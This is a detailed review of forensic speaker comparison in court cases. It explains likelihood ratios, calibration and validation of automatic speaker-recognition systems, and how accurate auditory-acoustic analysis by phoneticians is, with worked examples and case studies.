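# Expert review of automatic speaker recognition in forensic casework

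## The question put to the expert, and where people and machines come in

In forensic speaker comparison, experts compare recorded voices to help a court decide who was speaking. A typical case begins with an intercepted mobile phone call in which a man arranges a drug delivery. He speaks for perhaps twenty seconds, with traffic in the background. The police later arrest a suspect, who denies being the caller, and record his interview in a quiet room. An expert receives both the call, termed the questioned recording, and the interview, termed the known recording.

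The two recordings may be of the same speaker, but almost everything else about them differs. *Introduction to Forensic Voice Comparison* (Morrison and Enzinger, 2019) lists the usual problems: only a few seconds of speech, background noise, echo, distortion from telephone networks, and compressed file formats. Practitioners call such differences between recordings mismatch, which can make one speaker sound like two or hide a real difference between two speakers.

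For decades, phoneticians compared voices in forensic cases by listening and measuring. Software now does a growing part of this work and produces a number, and laboratories disagree about what the phonetician should still do after that.

### Why the answer is a likelihood ratio

The court wants to know whether the suspect made the call. The recordings alone cannot settle that, so the expert answers a narrower question. Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024), in *From understanding to justifying*, put it roughly like this: how much more likely are these speech features if the same person speaks in both recordings than if the speakers are two different people from the relevant population? The answer is the likelihood ratio (LR). The relevant population is the set of people who could have made the call if the suspect did not, for example adult men with the accent heard on the call.

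The numerator of the likelihood ratio measures similarity, and the denominator measures typicality. Morrison and Enzinger use simulated pitch data to show how the two interact. The voice on the questioned recording has an average pitch of 99 Hz. That value has a probability density of 0.0279 under a statistical model of the known speaker and 0.0089 under a model of adult men in general, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.1. They then raise the population's average pitch by 10 Hz and change nothing else. The two voices are exactly as similar as before, but 99 Hz is now rarer, so the ratio rises to 6.68. Using the wrong population gives a wrong answer in the same way, because two men with ordinary male voices look remarkably alike when compared against a sample of women.

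What the trier of fact (the judge or jury) should do with the number follows from Bayes' rule in its odds form:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are the odds that the suspect is the speaker, given everything the trier of fact has heard before the voice evidence. The posterior odds are the odds once the voice evidence is included. In Morrison and Enzinger's example, the crime happens on an island of 101 people and the defendant is initially no more likely than anyone else to be the speaker, so the prior odds are 1 to 100. If the expert reports a likelihood ratio of 5, the posterior odds are 5 to 100, or 1 to 20, which is a probability of just under 5%. If the court already knows that the speaker is male, and half of the other islanders are men, the prior odds are 1 to 50, and the same likelihood ratio of 5 brings them to 1 to 10.

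An expert who testifies "same speaker" or "95% probable" needs prior odds. An expert who takes them from the rest of the case file is doing the court's job, and the court may then count the same evidence twice. Experts who make them up can report different probabilities from identical findings. Morrison and Enzinger point out that a flat identification is worse, because certainty corresponds to infinite odds, which no alibi could outweigh.

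A likelihood ratio is easy to misread. Cuellar (2025), in *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony*, describes the most common error as treating the ratio as if it were the posterior odds, which amounts to assuming prior odds of one to one. On the island, this error turns a probability of 5% into 83%. Even careful explanations can contain mistakes. OSAC's *Standard Guide to the Forensic Speaker Recognition Landscape* (2024), from the US body that drafts forensic standards, borrows a textbook example in which 80% divided by 10% gives a likelihood ratio of 8. The example describes the 80% as the share of very similar pairs that turned out to be one speaker, but the calculation requires the share of same-speaker pairs that are that similar.

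Many forensic statisticians regard this framework as the logically correct one, but some disagree about how a court should use it. Cuellar cites an argument by the statisticians Lund and Iyer that Bayesian reasoning does not justify a juror in adopting someone else's likelihood ratio. They think the expert should give jurors the information they need to form their own. The argument has some force here, because an expert's ratio depends on choices of population, data and model that another expert might have made differently. Many experts also express the strength of the evidence in words. On the scale of the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI), a ratio of 50 is "moderate" support, 500 is "moderately strong" and 5,000 is "strong".

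### Two methods, and two ways to score them

In auditory-acoustic analysis, a trained phonetician listens to both recordings and takes measurements. The phonetician listens for accent, the pronunciation of particular sounds, intonation, hesitations and voice quality, such as creakiness or breathiness. The measurements are mostly of pitch and formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, which appear as peaks in the spectrum of a vowel. The phonetician then judges how well the voices agree and how unusual the shared features are. The second judgement is usually based on experience, since population data exist for only a few features and accents.

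Automatic speaker recognition works on the signal as a whole. Traditional systems measure the shape of the sound spectrum about every 10 milliseconds, regardless of which vowel or consonant the speaker is producing. In current systems, a neural network condenses each recording into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a further step compares the two lists and returns a score. A higher score means more support for the recordings coming from the same speaker, but the number has no meaning on its own. The analyst uses recordings of known speakers to calibrate the score, which converts it into a likelihood ratio.

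Developers usually report accuracy as an equal error rate (EER). A system that must answer yes or no needs a threshold, and moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The EER is the error rate at the threshold where the rate of false acceptances equals the rate of false rejections (Forensic Magazine, *The Role of Automatic Speaker Recognition in the Investigative Process*). *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on vocal uniqueness, quotes EERs of 0.87% and 0.39% for two neural systems on a widely used benchmark. The lower figure means about four errors of each kind in a thousand comparisons. The review warns against applying such figures to other conditions, because changes of microphone, channel, language or noise can make the same systems substantially less accurate. The intercepted call differs from the police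 interview in several of these at once.

The equal error rate has another limit for court work. It depends only on how well the scores separate the two kinds of pair, and a court receives the number itself. Researchers therefore also use the log-likelihood-ratio cost (Cllr), which penalises each likelihood ratio according to how far it misleads:

Cllr = ½ × [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs ]

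A perfect method scores 0. A method that always gives LR = 1, and so provides the court with no information, scores 1. If a different-speaker pair mistakenly gets a ratio of 1.1, the penalty is 1.07. If it gets 1,000, the penalty is 9.97, although a plain count of errors would treat the two alike.

A test with four pairs shows the whole calculation. Two same-speaker pairs receive ratios of 20 and 0.5, and two different-speaker pairs receive 0.05 and 0.1. The same-speaker penalties are 0.07 and 1.58, with an average of 0.83. The different-speaker penalties are 0.07 and 0.14, with an average of 0.10. Cllr is half the sum of these averages, or 0.47. The equal error rate is zero, because a threshold of 0.3 separates the pairs perfectly. If all four ratios are multiplied by 100, the equal error rate is still zero, but the different-speaker pairs now have ratios of 5 and 10, which wrongly support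 the same-speaker hypothesis. Cllr rises to 1.52, and a court would do better without this evidence. A system can therefore be excellent at telling voices apart and still give the court misleading ratios, which is why calibration matters in casework.

### Four jobs for a human

People enter this process at four places, and much of the argument about "keeping a human involved" runs them together.

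A person has to prepare the machine's input. In the drug case, that means removing the other party to the call and any stretches without speech, deciding whether enough speech is left, and choosing recordings of other people that resemble those in the case for calibration and testing. Durán and colleagues, some of whom work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, call the choice of data the most important subjective judgement left to the expert. If the expert overlooks a relevant condition, the likelihood ratio can be too high or too low, and the accuracy test will be flawed.

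A phonetician may also analyse the voices by the auditory-acoustic method and reach a separate conclusion. This is a second examination of the same evidence and does not depend on the software.

When reviewing the machine's output, the expert starts from a result and decides whether to confirm, qualify or overrule it. For example, the software may strongly support the view that the caller and the suspect are the same person, while the reviewer hears two different regional accents. OSAC's guide treats such a difference as powerful evidence against the two being the same person, since few people have mastered two dialects. Laboratory policy determines whether and how the reviewer may act on it.

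Finally, someone explains the result in court. Durán and colleagues expect judges and jurors to base their trust largely on scientific consensus and the practitioner's training and certification, and experts to rely more on technical grounds such as validation. If they are right, the practitioner who testifies lends credibility to a number whose technical basis the court will hardly examine.

The field's terms don't clearly distinguish these jobs. OSAC calls "human automatic speaker recognition" a conflated term, noting that it has covered both an operator who prepares files for the software and a phonetician who carries out a full analysis alongside it. "Human-supervised automatic", the usual phrase in the engineering literature, mostly refers to preparing and choosing data. A laboratory can therefore truthfully report that a human took part in every case even if nobody with phonetic training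 listened to the voices.

The dispute is mainly about independent analysis and review, since hardly anyone disputes that a person must prepare the input and answer for the result in court. Morrison and Enzinger found that some practitioners report the output of the statistical model directly, while others combine it with what they heard and measured to reach a subjective judgement. The case for reporting it directly is that software is less open to bias than people are, and that a laboratory can test it on a large number of pairs, which Durán and colleagues consider infeasible for a human method. If an expert then adjusts the output by an untested amount, those tests no longer apply to the result. The case for involving a phonetician is that traditional systems make no explicit use of accent, individual sounds or intonation, and that a listener may notice a problem with a recording that the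 software misses. Both arguments depend on facts, above all how often the human correction is right.

### How common each method is

The surveys of practice are old and describe earlier generations of software. The first international survey, Gold and French's *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparison* (2011), covered 36 experts from 13 countries. By Morrison and Enzinger's count, 25 of the 35 experts whose methods were reported combined auditory and acoustic analysis, and 7 used an automatic system. Gold and French later gave the automatic share as 17%, which would be 6 experts. An earlier conference report on the survey, *An international investigation of forensic speaker comparison practices* (2011), covered 34 experts, who estimated that they had handled nearly 18,000 cases in total. It found that practice approached consensus on hardly any question.

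In INTERPOL's survey of police agencies, published in 2016, 44 of the 91 agencies that replied had some capability in speaker recognition, and many of those used several methods. Auditory-acoustic analysis with a subjective conclusion was the most common, used by 25 agencies. Twenty-one compared spectrograms (pictures of the sound) by eye, mostly while also listening, a practice that descends from the discredited "voiceprint" method of the 1960s. Twenty used human-supervised automatic systems, and 9 reported fully automatic ones, which Morrison and Enzinger assume were used for investigations and not in court. Half of the 44 still reported their conclusions simply as identification, exclusion or "inconclusive", and only 18 used likelihood ratios, in numbers or words.

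The most detailed figures come from *International Practices in Forensic Speaker Comparisons* (Gold and French, 2019), which collected answers from 39 practitioners in 23 countries up to 2017. The share using automatic speaker recognition had risen to 41.2%, or 14 people, perhaps partly because the number of government laboratories responding had more than doubled. All 14 added human analysis of the voices, which phoneticians did in half of the cases and engineers in the other half.

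Users had no common way to combine the two results. Three merged them into one overall conclusion on a verbal or probability scale, one always presented them separately, and others spoke of "cross-verification" without saying what it involved. Six of the 14 users did not calibrate their automatic system, and six did not test it under conditions relevant to the case. Many systems could reject a recording as unsuitable, and most let the user override the rejection. Four users never or almost never did so, while one never accepted a rejection.

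Reporting had moved towards the likelihood ratio. In 2011 a fifth of respondents used one, in words or numbers. By 2017 about two fifths did, and nearly a quarter more used "support statements", a simpler, related format. Only about 5% simply answered that the speakers were the same or different, compared with half of INTERPOL's police agencies. Gold and French recruited largely through professional networks, whose members are probably the most likely to follow debates about method, so their figures may overstate how far the field as a whole has moved.

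No newer international count has replaced these. *How we use automatic speaker comparison in forensic practice*, an account by practitioners who combine software with human analysis, describes automatic methods as "rapidly gaining ground". Durán and colleagues reported in 2024 that a growing number of forensic scientists used them, often alongside human analysis, but that human analysis was still the most common method. When Yang and colleagues reviewed practice by jurisdiction in August 2026, they had to rely on the INTERPOL survey and the answers from 2017. They found that a 2017 Chinese police standard prescribes listening and spectrogram comparison, with conclusions that run from "same speaker" to exclusion. They also found that Japan's police research institute still describes its work as identification by voiceprint.

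## Producing an automatic result that fits the case

Most of the work in an automatic comparison happens before the software compares the two voices. According to the encyclopedia entry *Forensic voice comparison* (2022), the practitioner adopts the hypotheses, assesses the conditions of the two recordings and selects data to suit them, and software measures and compares the voices. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic scientist at Aston University, and his collaborators call this the human-supervised automatic approach.

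The practitioner also tests the system before using it on the case, but does not adjust its answer afterwards. Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison*, treat the calculated likelihood ratio as the expert's conclusion on the strength of the evidence, in order to reduce bias. A conclusion that comes straight from someone's judgement can shift with what that person expects to find, and they argue that confining judgement to the earliest steps substantially reduces this danger. An analyst who chooses comparison data before any score exists cannot choose them to produce a welcome score. The analyst loses this safeguard by going back for different data after seeing an unwelcome result.

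### Preparing the two recordings

The practitioner first writes down the two competing hypotheses, which means defining the population of men other than the suspect who might have made the call. Testing the software cannot expose a mistake in this step, because the system would correctly answer the wrong question. Morrison and colleagues therefore want the report to state the hypotheses and the population, so that the court can decide whether the question is the right one.

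The practitioner next cuts each recording down to the speech of the person in question, which engineers call diarization. This is easy when the two sides of a phone call are on separate channels, as they often are. Otherwise the practitioner has to go by what the speakers say and how they take turns. OSAC's *Issues in Data Processing and Relevant Population Selection* (2022) advises examiners who do not know the language to consult someone fluent or withdraw from the case. If a few sentences from the other party are left in, the software treats them as the caller's own. The score does not reveal this error, so somebody has to listen to the edited file again to find it.

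*Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) describes how one team did this in a real case. The speakers were women with Australian accents who had phoned call centres from mobile phones. One practitioner edited the questioned recordings and another the known recordings, so that neither listened closely to both. They removed overlapping talk, distorted passages, raised voices and speech that sounded agitated. A third practitioner, who took no further part in the case, checked their work, waiting two months between the two sets to avoid comparing the voices from memory. If the checker and the editor did not agree at once on how to correct a passage, they dropped it. These precautions were meant to stop the three from comparing the voices by ear, which is what a phonetician does in an auditory-acoustic analysis.

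The practitioner must then decide whether the remaining speech is long enough and clear enough. According to OSAC, a sample of less than about 20 seconds covers only some of a speaker's sounds and sound combinations, while more than 60 seconds usually gives reasonable coverage. One-word answers are less useful than the same length of conversation. Practitioners cannot make up for a recording that is too short. In *Florida v. Zimmerman*, a 2013 murder case that depended partly on a scream in the background of an emergency call, practitioners working for the prosecution joined copies of the signal together to reach their software's minimum length. OSAC rules this out because a copy adds no new speech.

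Processing that makes speech easier for a person to understand may make the software less accurate, so OSAC accepts optional processing only where research has shown a benefit. With a long recording, the examiner has more freedom to choose which parts to use, and can leave out a whispered passage, for example, to make the two samples more comparable. Each such choice can introduce bias, and OSAC wants examiners to document what they removed and preserve the original.

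Tests with recent software show how much short recordings worsen the results. In *Validation of an embedding-based forensic voice comparison system using short speech samples*, Wang, Zhang and Chan (2026) used forensically realistic speech from 90 speakers of Hong Kong Cantonese and 90 of Northeast Mandarin. They varied the amount of speech from 2 to 20 seconds and the number of calibration speakers from 20 to 60. The worst results came with 2 seconds and 20 speakers, where Cllr was 0.702 for Cantonese and 0.884 for Mandarin. A useless method scores 1, which is not much higher. The best results were 0.112 and 0.172, with 19 and 20 seconds of speech respectively. Most of the improvement came in the first 10 seconds. Based on these results, the twenty-second call in the drug case could yield useful evidence if the practitioner can find data that suit the call in every other respect.

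A practitioner may also conclude at this point that the software is unsuitable. *Automatic speaker comparison*, the Netherlands Forensic Institute's public description of its system, explains that the institute's experts reassess in every case whether they can use the system. The software can fail on some kinds of speech, such as whispering and shouting, however long the recording is.

### Choosing comparison speakers and recordings

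Morrison, Ochoa and Thiruvaran (2012), in *Database selection for forensic voice comparison*, argue for narrowing the relevant population beyond sex, language and accent. They reason that investigators only submit two recordings if the voices sound fairly similar to them. Even a suspect who is not the caller will therefore sound similar to the caller, and the comparison speakers should be similar enough that the police would have submitted their recordings too. Gerlach, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring speaker similarity based selection of relevant populations*, tried out a way to automate the selection, using phonetic features to pick the speakers who would sound most and least like the questioned voice.

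The choice of population matters because similar voices tend to get higher scores. If the population is random men, a high score between different speakers looks rare, so the evidence looks strong. The same score is more common among men who sound like the caller. The practical weakness of the 2012 argument is that a laboratory has to guess what a police officer would have found similar, and two laboratories may guess differently.

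*Experiments with Two Forensic Automatic Speaker Comparison Systems Using Reference Populations*, by van der Vloed, Jessen and Gfroerer, includes tests in which the comparison speakers sometimes spoke a different language from the people in the test. Likelihood ratios were then generally higher than when the languages matched. Likelihood ratios that are too high work against the suspect, because they make evidence for a match look stronger and evidence against one look weaker.

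The recordings, like the speakers, have to fit the case. One recording in each test pair should resemble the questioned recording and the other the known recording, so that the data contain the same mismatch as the case. For the drug case, one should be a short mobile phone call with traffic noise and the other an interview in a quiet room. If two years passed between the call and the interview, the recordings in each pair should also be about two years apart, because voices change with age.

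An examiner can't match every condition of a case, and research is a poor guide to which conditions matter most. In 2017 OSAC invited at least 49 experts to rate 27 conditions for their importance in casework and for how well research explained them. The 16 who replied rated emotional and cognitive stress among the most important, but OSAC found little empirical evidence of how emotional stress affects the software. Most studies also vary one condition at a time, although a case usually combines several. For example, there is probably no database with recordings of frightened callers who are outdoors and on a bad line.

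Laboratories that lack recordings that match the case often simulate them by passing clean recordings through the same compression as the case recording or by adding noise and echo. OSAC wants evidence that the simulation gives results comparable to those from real recordings, because some techniques produce misleading results. *Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Njegovec, 2025) shows how to check this by comparing a simulated phone call with a real intercept of the same speech, using a Dutch database in which several devices recorded the speech simultaneously.

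The number of speakers seems to matter less than their suitability. Wang and colleagues found that adding calibration speakers had a minor effect compared with adding speech, although results fluctuated more with fewer than 30 speakers, especially when samples were short. If the practitioner can neither find nor collect suitable data, OSAC and the 2021 consensus recommend stopping the examination.

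### From recordings to a score

Weber and colleagues describe each stage of the E3FS3 system, whose code is open for inspection. Once the data are ready, the system discards the stretches that contain no speech. It then measures the energy in 40 frequency bands, using 25-millisecond windows that start every 10 milliseconds. A neural network condenses these measurements into 512 numbers, called the speaker embedding. The developers trained the network on about a million recordings to tell some 6,000 speakers apart, so the embedding mostly reflects properties that distinguish speakers.

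The phone line and the room still affect the embedding. A statistical step therefore reduces its 512 numbers to 120, favouring combinations that separate speakers over those that vary between recordings of the same speaker. Another model then calculates how probable the two recordings' embeddings would be if one person had produced both recordings, and how probable they would be if two people had, given how much embeddings usually vary within and between speakers. The score comes from comparing these two probabilities.

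The practitioner chooses which system to use and which recordings to use to train these last two steps. A bad choice will usually lead to poor performance in a test. Weber and colleagues first tried E3FS3 on a public benchmark that imitates a real case by comparing a 46-second landline call with office noise in the background to an interview in an echoing room. Its Cllr of 0.208 equalled the best result published on those data at the time. The E3FS3 figures come from an earlier generation of software, however. Sigona and Grimaldi (2023), in *Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition*, beat the earlier best on the same benchmark with a newer type of network, which Wang and colleagues also used.

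### Calibration: what a score of 5 is worth

Suppose the software gives the call and the interview a score of 5. To interpret this score, the analyst runs the software on many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known. Scores average 6 for same-speaker pairs and 0 for different-speaker pairs. Each set of scores follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 2.

The likelihood ratio is the height of the same-speaker curve at 5 divided by the height of the different-speaker curve at 5, or 0.176 divided by 0.0088. Because the two curves have the same spread, a short formula gives the natural logarithm of the ratio:

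ln LR = [(score − different-speaker mean)² − (score − same-speaker mean)²] ÷ (2 × standard deviation²)

With these numbers, ln LR = (5² − 1²) ÷ 8 = 3, so the likelihood ratio is e³, or about 20.

Now suppose the comparison speakers had the wrong accent. Men with the caller's accent sound more like him, so pairs of different speakers from that group score 2 on average instead of 0. Nothing else changes. The formula now gives (3² − 1²) ÷ 8 = 1, for a likelihood ratio of e¹, or about 2.7. With prior odds of 1 to 50, the probability that the suspect is the caller falls from 29% with the first ratio to 5% with the second.

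Both calculations are correct for the data used, but the software cannot determine which data were right. Only a person who recognises the accent, or asks someone who does, can find the mistake. In this example, the choice of data changes the strength of the evidence by a factor of more than seven.

Many systems, including E3FS3, use logistic regression instead of the two curves to relate scores directly to log likelihood ratios. In the example, this relationship is a straight line: ln LR = 1.5 × score − 4.5 for the first set of data, and ln LR = score − 4 for the second. E3FS3 also pulls the line slightly towards neutral values, which makes it less likely to overstate the evidence in either direction.

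Experts disagree about whose voices should supply the same-speaker scores. Ramos, Maroñas and Lozano-Diez (2017), in *Bayesian Strategies for Likelihood Ratio Computation in Forensic Voice Comparison*, argue that the scores should come from the suspect's own recordings, because the hypothesis is about him and scores are distributed differently from person to person. But a laboratory rarely has many recordings of a suspect, and a bell curve fitted to a few scores can produce absurdly large ratios at the extremes. Ramos and colleagues used a model that allows for uncertainty about the curve's centre and width, and it clearly outperformed the usual method when scores were scarce. E3FS3 instead uses same-speaker pairs from many other people. This gives the analyst far more data, but it slightly changes the question, from one about the suspect to one about a typical speaker from the population.

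Calibration also changes what a likelihood ratio means. The ratio is usually introduced as similarity divided by typicality. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, Vergeer (2026) points out that this no longer strictly holds after calibration, because the score has in effect become the evidence. The ratio then expresses how much more probable such a score is if the recordings come from one speaker than if they come from two. Vergeer would prefer models that produce well-calibrated ratios directly, but these rarely fit complex data such as speech well. Vergeer's own attempt, on glass fragments, came closer than earlier ones, but its Cllr was still 1.5 times that of the best calibrated system. Laboratories therefore have good reason to keep the calibration step for now.

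### Validation and when to stop

Validation means running the finished system on further pairs with known answers and checking the likelihood ratios it gives. The 2021 consensus sets out how to do this for a court case. It had 13 authors, two of them anonymous, and seven further supporters. They included researchers, practitioners from government laboratories and a member of a Dutch public prosecutor's office. The recommendations are not binding. Most of the people who agreed to them already worked with likelihood ratios, so the consensus cannot show how many other practitioners accept its terms.

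The consensus recommends testing the system only on speakers whose voices were not used to train or calibrate it, because a system performs unrealistically well on speakers from its own training or calibration data. If speakers are scarce, the laboratory can use cross-validation, recalibrating the system for each test pair without any score that involves the speakers in that pair. A laboratory may validate the system in advance for conditions it often encounters, or carry out a new validation for a single case. Either way, the practitioner should describe the data to the court and acknowledge that judging them suitable was subjective.

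The results should include the Cllr and a Tippett plot, which has two curves. One shows the share of same-speaker pairs with a likelihood ratio at or below each value, and the other shows the share of different-speaker pairs with a ratio at or above it. In a well-calibrated system, the curves cross near a ratio of 1. If they cross well above or below 1, the ratios are systematically too high or too low, and the practitioner should not go on to compare the case recordings.

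The accent mistake shows why both checks are necessary. If the laboratory calibrates with the wrong men but validates with the right ones, the Cllr is about 0.68, which is worse than the 0.51 proper calibration would have given but still below 1. The Tippett plot reveals the error because its curves cross at a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. If the laboratory uses the wrong men for both steps, however, the curves cross at 1 and the Cllr is an excellent 0.24. The wrong data then exaggerate both the strength of the evidence and the quality of the system, and neither check reveals the error.

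The consensus accepts only 1 as the pass mark for Cllr, because any well-calibrated system with a lower value provides some information, even if its likelihood ratios are all close to neutral, and several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a strong case. This reasoning is sound, but systems of very different quality can all pass, so the Cllr value and the range of likelihood ratios are more informative to a court than the pass itself. The consensus also does not specify how many speakers are enough.

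After the comparison, the practitioner also checks the result against the range of ratios from the validation. If the validation produced ratios between 1/1000 and 100 and the case recordings yield 10,000, the result is suspicious according to the consensus, probably because of a mistake such as using data that do not represent the caller's population or the conditions of the call. The validation supports a value inside the range or just beyond it. This check can give the practitioner a reason to distrust an output without listening to the voices. It catches only results that are too extreme, so the ratio of 20 from the accent example would pass.

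### The E3FS3 case validation

In the call-centre case, Weber and colleagues followed the consensus. They set aside the questioned recordings with the poorest sound, which were unlikely to produce likelihood ratios far from 1. For the known speaker, they chose the seven longest calls in one format, each with about two minutes of speech, and averaged their embeddings. The remaining questioned recordings were in three compression formats, one of which matched the known recordings.

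The team took comparison speakers from a database of Australian English and put its clean recordings through a simulated mobile network, a landline and the compression used by the call centres. Of 233 women, they used 125 to train the later stages of the system and 108 to calibrate and validate it. This gave 108 same-speaker and 11,556 different-speaker comparisons for each condition. The team had first run the same procedure on recordings of men. If the system had done badly, they could have changed it without tuning it to the women's data used in the final test.

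The published results use round durations instead of the exact ones from the case. Each range below covers the three compression formats.

| Questioned speech | Cllr, women | Cllr, men |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.374–0.456 | 0.330–0.376 |
| 10 s | 0.238–0.349 | 0.156–0.253 |
| 20 s | 0.184–0.214 | 0.100–0.136 |
| 30 s | 0.122–0.150 | 0.085–0.097 |
| 60 s | 0.106–0.120 | 0.069–0.090 |
| 90 s | 0.081–0.095 | 0.054–0.084 |
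| 180 s | 0.074–0.101 | 0.057–0.077 |

Accuracy improved quickly as duration increased to 30 seconds and levelled off at about 60 seconds for men and 90 for women. The format that matched the known recordings was not consistently better than the other two. Results were better for men than for women in 29 of the 30 combinations of duration and format tested. Weber and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was the larger set of women, a bias from the system's training or a real difference between male and female speech. A laboratory that had validated the system only on men would have overstated its accuracy in this case.

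The Tippett plots showed good calibration at every duration. With 5 seconds of speech, they supported likelihood ratios in the hundreds in either direction. With 30 seconds or more, the ratios reached the thousands in favour of the same speaker and the tens of thousands in favour of different speakers. The most extreme ratios against a match may come from pairs of women who sound so different that no investigator would have submitted them for comparison.

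The team then compared the case recordings and reported the likelihood ratios, all of which the validation supported. A second practitioner went through the report with a checklist based on the consensus. The validation was probably a little conservative, because most women in the database had only two recordings to average on the known side, while the case had seven.

The procedure is careful but still depends on human judgement where software cannot help. The lead practitioner judged that phone conversations between volunteers were similar enough to the calls in the case. The 11,556 different-speaker comparisons reuse the voices of the same 108 women, so they provide less evidence about rare pairs of similar voices than their number suggests. The people who validated the system had also built it. One of them, Morrison, directs a forensic company, and two others, Weber and Enzinger, had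 worked for that company on contract. An opposing expert can repeat the tests with the open code and published database, but whether those 108 women were the right comparison remains a matter of judgement.

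## Carrying out the human analysis, and how accurate it is

Phoneticians who compare two voices by the auditory-acoustic method combine listening with measurement, and they make many choices along the way. Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes (2023), in *What does method validation look like for forensic voice comparison*, think descriptions of the method have paid too little attention to those choices. The choices also make the method hard to test, because two analysts who follow the same procedure may still carry it out differently.

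### From listening to a conclusion

According to Counsel's *Identification by voice*, the analyst plays short stretches of each recording many times and writes down the speaker's pronunciation, usually in the International Phonetic Alphabet. Its symbols stand for sounds, so the transcript can show whether both speakers drop the same consonants or use the same vowel in "no". The analyst also notes voice quality, rhythm, tempo, hesitations, and habits of grammar and vocabulary. To describe voice quality, forensic phoneticians have adapted an existing scheme called Vocal Profile Analysis.

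The analyst then uses software to measure pitch, vowel formants and sometimes speech rate. *Auditory-instrumental forensic speaker recognition* (Gfroerer, 2003) reports that analysts at the German federal police combined about eight to twelve features in an average case, some judged by ear and some measured. For some features, such as average pitch and syllable rate, they could look up how common a value was.

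Even a pitch measurement depends on judgement. Suppose the caller in the drug case raised his voice over the traffic, while the suspect spoke quietly in the interview. Pitch changes with vocal effort, so comparing the two averages could suggest different speakers even if the caller was the suspect. The analyst first decides whether the recordings are good enough to measure pitch, then looks for passages in which both men speak about equally loudly. The analyst then chooses the software and settings, and whether to compare means, medians or ranges. Another phonetician might choose different passages and get a different result.

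Every pair of recordings contains both similarities and differences, whether or not the speaker is the same. For each similarity, the analyst asks how close it is and how unusual. A shared, uncommon pronunciation of "r" counts for more than a shared ordinary pitch. For each difference, the analyst asks whether the situation could explain it. Traffic noise could explain a higher pitch on a phone call, but probably not a vowel from a different regional accent.

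The analyst weighs these judgements together without a formula, drawing on training, research and earlier cases, and chooses a phrase such as "moderate support" from a verbal scale. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists* (2023), Kirchhübel and colleagues explain why UK experts avoid giving a number instead. In *R v Atkins and Atkins* (2009), the Court of Appeal was concerned that a number based on experience alone would lead jurors to think it came from a calculation. The Forensic Science Regulator's guidance of 2021 likewise reserves numbers for conclusions based on suitable data.

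A second phonetician can check the work by reading the notes and the report, or by analysing the recordings afresh before seeing the first conclusion. The fresh analysis is the stronger check, because a reader who already knows the conclusion may follow the reasoning that led to it. It also takes much more work, and many practitioners have no colleague to ask. In early 2023, Kirchhübel and colleagues counted about five people in the UK who did this work on their own, some with an assistant, and one company with four full-time analysts.

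### The tax calls in New South Wales

A 2012 trial in New South Wales shows how the weighing can go wrong. A woman was accused of lodging fraudulent tax returns through an automated telephone line, and the prosecution's expert compared the calls with her police interview. Morrison testified for the defence about the expert's report. Enzinger and Morrison (2017) later described and tested the approach in *Empirical test of the performance of an acoustic-phonetic approach*.

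The caller had answered "no" to many of the machine's questions. The expert said she heard the same newer Australian pronunciation of the word in both recordings, with a vowel that glides towards "oi". According to research she cited, only a small share of Australians use it, mainly women under 30, so a shared "oi" would be some evidence that the speakers were the same person. However, she reported no formant measurements and included no pictures of the defendant's own vowels. She also gave no test results showing how reliably she could recognise this pronunciation.

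She also reported that both voices had an average pitch somewhat above 200 Hz, which she described as normal to slightly high for a woman. Two women picked at random could easily both have such a pitch, so Enzinger and Morrison put the likelihood ratio for pitch at about 1. The expert nevertheless listed pitch among the "substantial similarities" that supported her conclusion, giving hardly any weight to how typical it was.

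To find out how much these features could contribute, Enzinger and Morrison built a statistical system around them. They took recordings of 136 Australian women, simulated the telephone line and the interview room, and marked 8,025 vowels by hand. For each vowel, they measured the average pitch and the path of the second formant, which rises in the "oi" pronunciation. Tests on 53 of the women, with 86 same-speaker and 4,628 different-speaker comparisons, gave a poor Cllr of 0.834. An automatic system of a now-obsolete type scored 0.401 on the same comparisons, and merging the two systems lowered this to 0.360. Giving the automatic system recordings of another 106 women instead lowered it to 0.363, without the manual work.

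These results make it doubtful that the two features could justify "substantial support" over a telephone line. They do not measure the expert's own accuracy, which nobody tested. She also listened to voice quality, which the statistical system left out, and she had more vowels to work with. The case recordings contained 15 and 107 examples of "no", while the test recordings had medians of 3 and 36.

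### Tests of trained experts

Kirchhübel and colleagues say such a test has to cover the analyst as well as the method. They prefer to test an expert on recordings whose speakers are known, and to examine both the conclusion and the work that led to it. Some UK practitioners had suggested validating each feature separately, but that would mean testing dozens of features in many accents and recording conditions, and then testing how analysts combine them. Many features also have no true value to check against, since even an average pitch is an estimate.

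They tried this on Kirchhübel herself. Brown searched a government speech database that Kirchhübel had never used and found nine suitable pairs of recordings of men. Brown and two other speech researchers then agreed on one pair that seemed neither too easy nor too hard. In one recording, a man reports a crime to the police by telephone. In the other, a man some distance from the microphone asks a car dealer about buying a car. The recordings contained about 60 and 80 seconds of speech. Kirchhübel knew it was a test but otherwise treated it as a case, and wrote a full report.

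Foulkes, who was independent of Kirchhübel's company, reviewed the work. He analysed the recordings himself before reading her notes, and did not know whether the speakers were the same. They were the same, and Kirchhübel found "moderately strong" support for this while Foulkes found "moderate" support. The two experts measured identical average pitch values, though he had used her edited sound files. Their analyses differed mostly in wording. For example, she wrote that the speaker dropped the "r" in "from", and he wrote that the speaker greatly reduced it.

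The exercise shows that two experienced phoneticians can hear much the same things in a recording. It provides little evidence of accuracy, because a guess had a 50% chance of being right. The two conclusions also differ more than their wording suggests. On the ENFSI scale, they can correspond to likelihood ratios that differ by a factor of ten, although neither expert calculated a ratio.

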